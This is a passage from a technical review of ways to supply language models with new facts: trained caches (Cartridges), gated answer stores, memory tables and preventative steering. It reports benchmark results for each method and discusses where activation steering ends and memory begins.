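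On average, these caches matched the quality of keeping the document in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. One of them held a textbook on Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The book was nearly four times too long to fit in Llama 8B's prompt. The model translated Kalamang better with the cache than with as much of the book as would fit.

Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained a separate cache for each document and tested Qwen3-8B on five datasets. The scores are out of 100, although the datasets use different measures:

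| Documents | No document | Document in the prompt | Cache 10 times smaller | Cache 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients' records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Research papers | 19.2 | 56.7 | 54.1 | 53.1 |
| Company accounts | 2.9 | 66.8 | 50.7 | 23.0 |
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 74.7 |

The caches clearly gave the model information it did not otherwise have. They did worst on company accounts, which are full of exact figures, but even there a cache half the size of the document's own cache scored 62.7.

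The entries also have to be distinguishable. When Hardalov and colleagues trained caches for 20 patients separately, the model scored 73.6 with only the right patient's cache loaded but 26.0 with all 20 loaded. Guessing would score 20. Training the caches together raised these scores to 79.0 and 77.8. When some of the jointly trained caches were left out, the model scored only 27 to 31 on questions about patients whose caches were missing, so each patient's facts were in that patient's cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues had successfully combined separately trained caches, but only two at a time.

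The keys may need less training than the values. Diaz (2025), in *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, found that training changed the values a lot and the keys very little. Replacing a cache's keys with those from a cache for a different text reduced Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers about patients from 76 to 68 out of 200. Diaz concludes that keys direct attention in a general way and that values hold most of the content. But the model answered only 34 questions correctly both before and after the swap, and chance would predict about 26, so the swap disrupted more than the totals suggest.

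Trained caches are also much larger than steering vectors. At 100 times compression, the cache for an average patient's record takes up about 16 megabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much as one steering vector for a model of this size. These experiments therefore don't show how much of the caches' success comes from selecting the right entry and how much from their larger size.

### Asking in different words

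A store can give perfect answers without helping the model to understand the facts. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, attached such a store to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each entry contains a question and its answer as text. When a user asks something, the system finds the most similar stored question, and a small classifier decides whether to trust the match. If it does, the system mixes the stored answer into the model's predictions:

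p = 0.2 · p_model + 0.8 · p_stored

p_stored gives the stored answer's next token a probability of 1, so that token has a probability of at least 0.8 in the mixture and is always chosen when the model picks the most probable token. The researchers call this "gated answer copying".

The researchers chose 200 questions that each model got wrong and wrote the answers into the store. Exact matches rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama and 99.5% for Mistral. Of 400 questions the models had answered correctly before, they got only one wrong afterwards, about the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name*. But the researchers tested the new facts with the same questions they had used to write them, so the test shows that the store can return an entry but not whether it can recognise a rephrased question.

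Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, did test a new wording. They added memory tables at two layers of a frozen GPT-2 and trained them on 50 invented facts, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". At each position, the last two or three tokens determine which table rows the model reads. The researchers trained either the rows alone or both the rows and the matrices that convert them into changes to the activations.

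Both versions completed every training sentence correctly, but neither gave an exact-match answer to any question about the same facts. Exact match is a strict measure here because it rejects a correct answer given in a full sentence. The right answer appeared somewhere in the output for 5.3% of questions when the researchers trained only the rows, and for 28.7% when they also trained the matrices.

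Even these figures may overstate what the model learned. The researchers asked about 50 invented subjects whose facts they had not written into the model. When they trained the matrices, 31.3% of the answers contained another subject's fact of the same kind. With the sentence form, this happened for 81.3% of these subjects.

The addresses help explain these mistakes. "Altherion was founded in the year" ends with the same three words as the sentence about any other founding, so at that point the model reads the same rows for every subject. A question ends differently, and at its last token the model reads none of the rows trained on the facts.

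KBLaM makes each key from a name and a property, which suits facts better than a key made from the last few words. Cartridges add training on many different questions. Gao and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 with newly added tables, which is a hard case, so their results don't predict how well a larger model would do with better keys.

### Learning facts while steering a trait

Engineers can also put new facts into the weights and use a steering vector to limit the side effects. Fine-tuning a model on new facts tends to make it hallucinate more, as Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*. One possible reason is that, along with the facts, the model learns a general tendency to assert things even when its confidence is low.

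Preventative steering is meant to stop this by adding the hallucination vector during training and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less towards it. Suppose the training examples favour an activation of 5 along the hallucination direction, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training changes the weights to supply the other 3. If the steering vector supplies those 3, training doesn't have to change the weights to do so, and the activation returns to 2 when the engineer removes the vector.

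Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1,000 facts from after its training. They turned each fact into 20 questions with answers for training and tested it with another wording. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model normally and steered it away from hallucination only when it answered. They chose strengths that brought hallucination back to its original level, about 20 on a scale from 0 to 100:

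| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 6% | Original level |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | Not the main comparison |
| Preventative steering | 79% | Largely preserved |
| Steering while answering | 37% | Substantially lower |

Training can therefore separate traits from facts to a considerable extent. Preventative steering kept about 84% of the improvement in fact accuracy, while steering the finished model kept about 36%. The ordinary fine-tuned model had the facts in its weights, so subtracting a trait vector must have interfered with its ability or tendency to state them. The fall in MMLU scores suggests that at least some of this was general damage.

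The separation is less clear in other tests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples that encouraged hallucination. Even at the highest steering strength, the models' hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above. Yet the same steering greatly changed how they responded to harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of such requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while MMLU and coherence scores hardly changed.

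Part of that fall may have occurred because the vector kept the hallucination examples from damaging the model's refusals. The researchers also steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may be why the trait changed so little. Still, the vector affected more than the trait it was named after. Neither study tried to put the facts into a vector, so the results show that a vector can change how a model learns facts, but not whether a vector could contain them.

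### Where steering ends and memory begins

There is no sharp mathematical boundary between steering and a cache of facts. Like a learned prefix, the cache takes some attention away from the prompt and adds what Wang and colleagues call "query-dependent bias vectors" to a head's output. If the cache has one entry with a fixed weight, this amounts to constant steering of the head's output, and if that weight varies, it resembles a gated steering vector. With thousands of entries for different facts, the cache is a memory that the model searches.

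Steering's effects can persist in the key-value cache. After Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed their steering vector, the keys and values it had altered remained, and the model could still detect the injected concept.

A Cartridge counts as activation steering under a broad definition, because it changes the model's activations and leaves its weights alone. But the term stops being useful once an intervention stores separate facts and the ones used depend on the question. Calling a cached medical record a steering vector would obscure that someone had to supply the record. The method in *Knowledge Packs* is better described as a prompt that the model has read in advance.

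Some of the other methods are not activation steering even under the broad definition. The *Mixture-of-Memories* store changes the probabilities of the output words rather than the activations. Fine-tuning puts facts into the weights. So does the method Dhankhar and colleagues study, in which a second network generates a LoRA adapter that contains the facts.

These methods also differ in how much they depend on the language model. A person could read the answers in the *Mixture-of-Memories* store without any model, but a Cartridge is a set of numbers that produces an answer or a translation only when its model uses it. The Cartridge is therefore much better evidence that a frozen model can reason with facts that reach it only through its activations.
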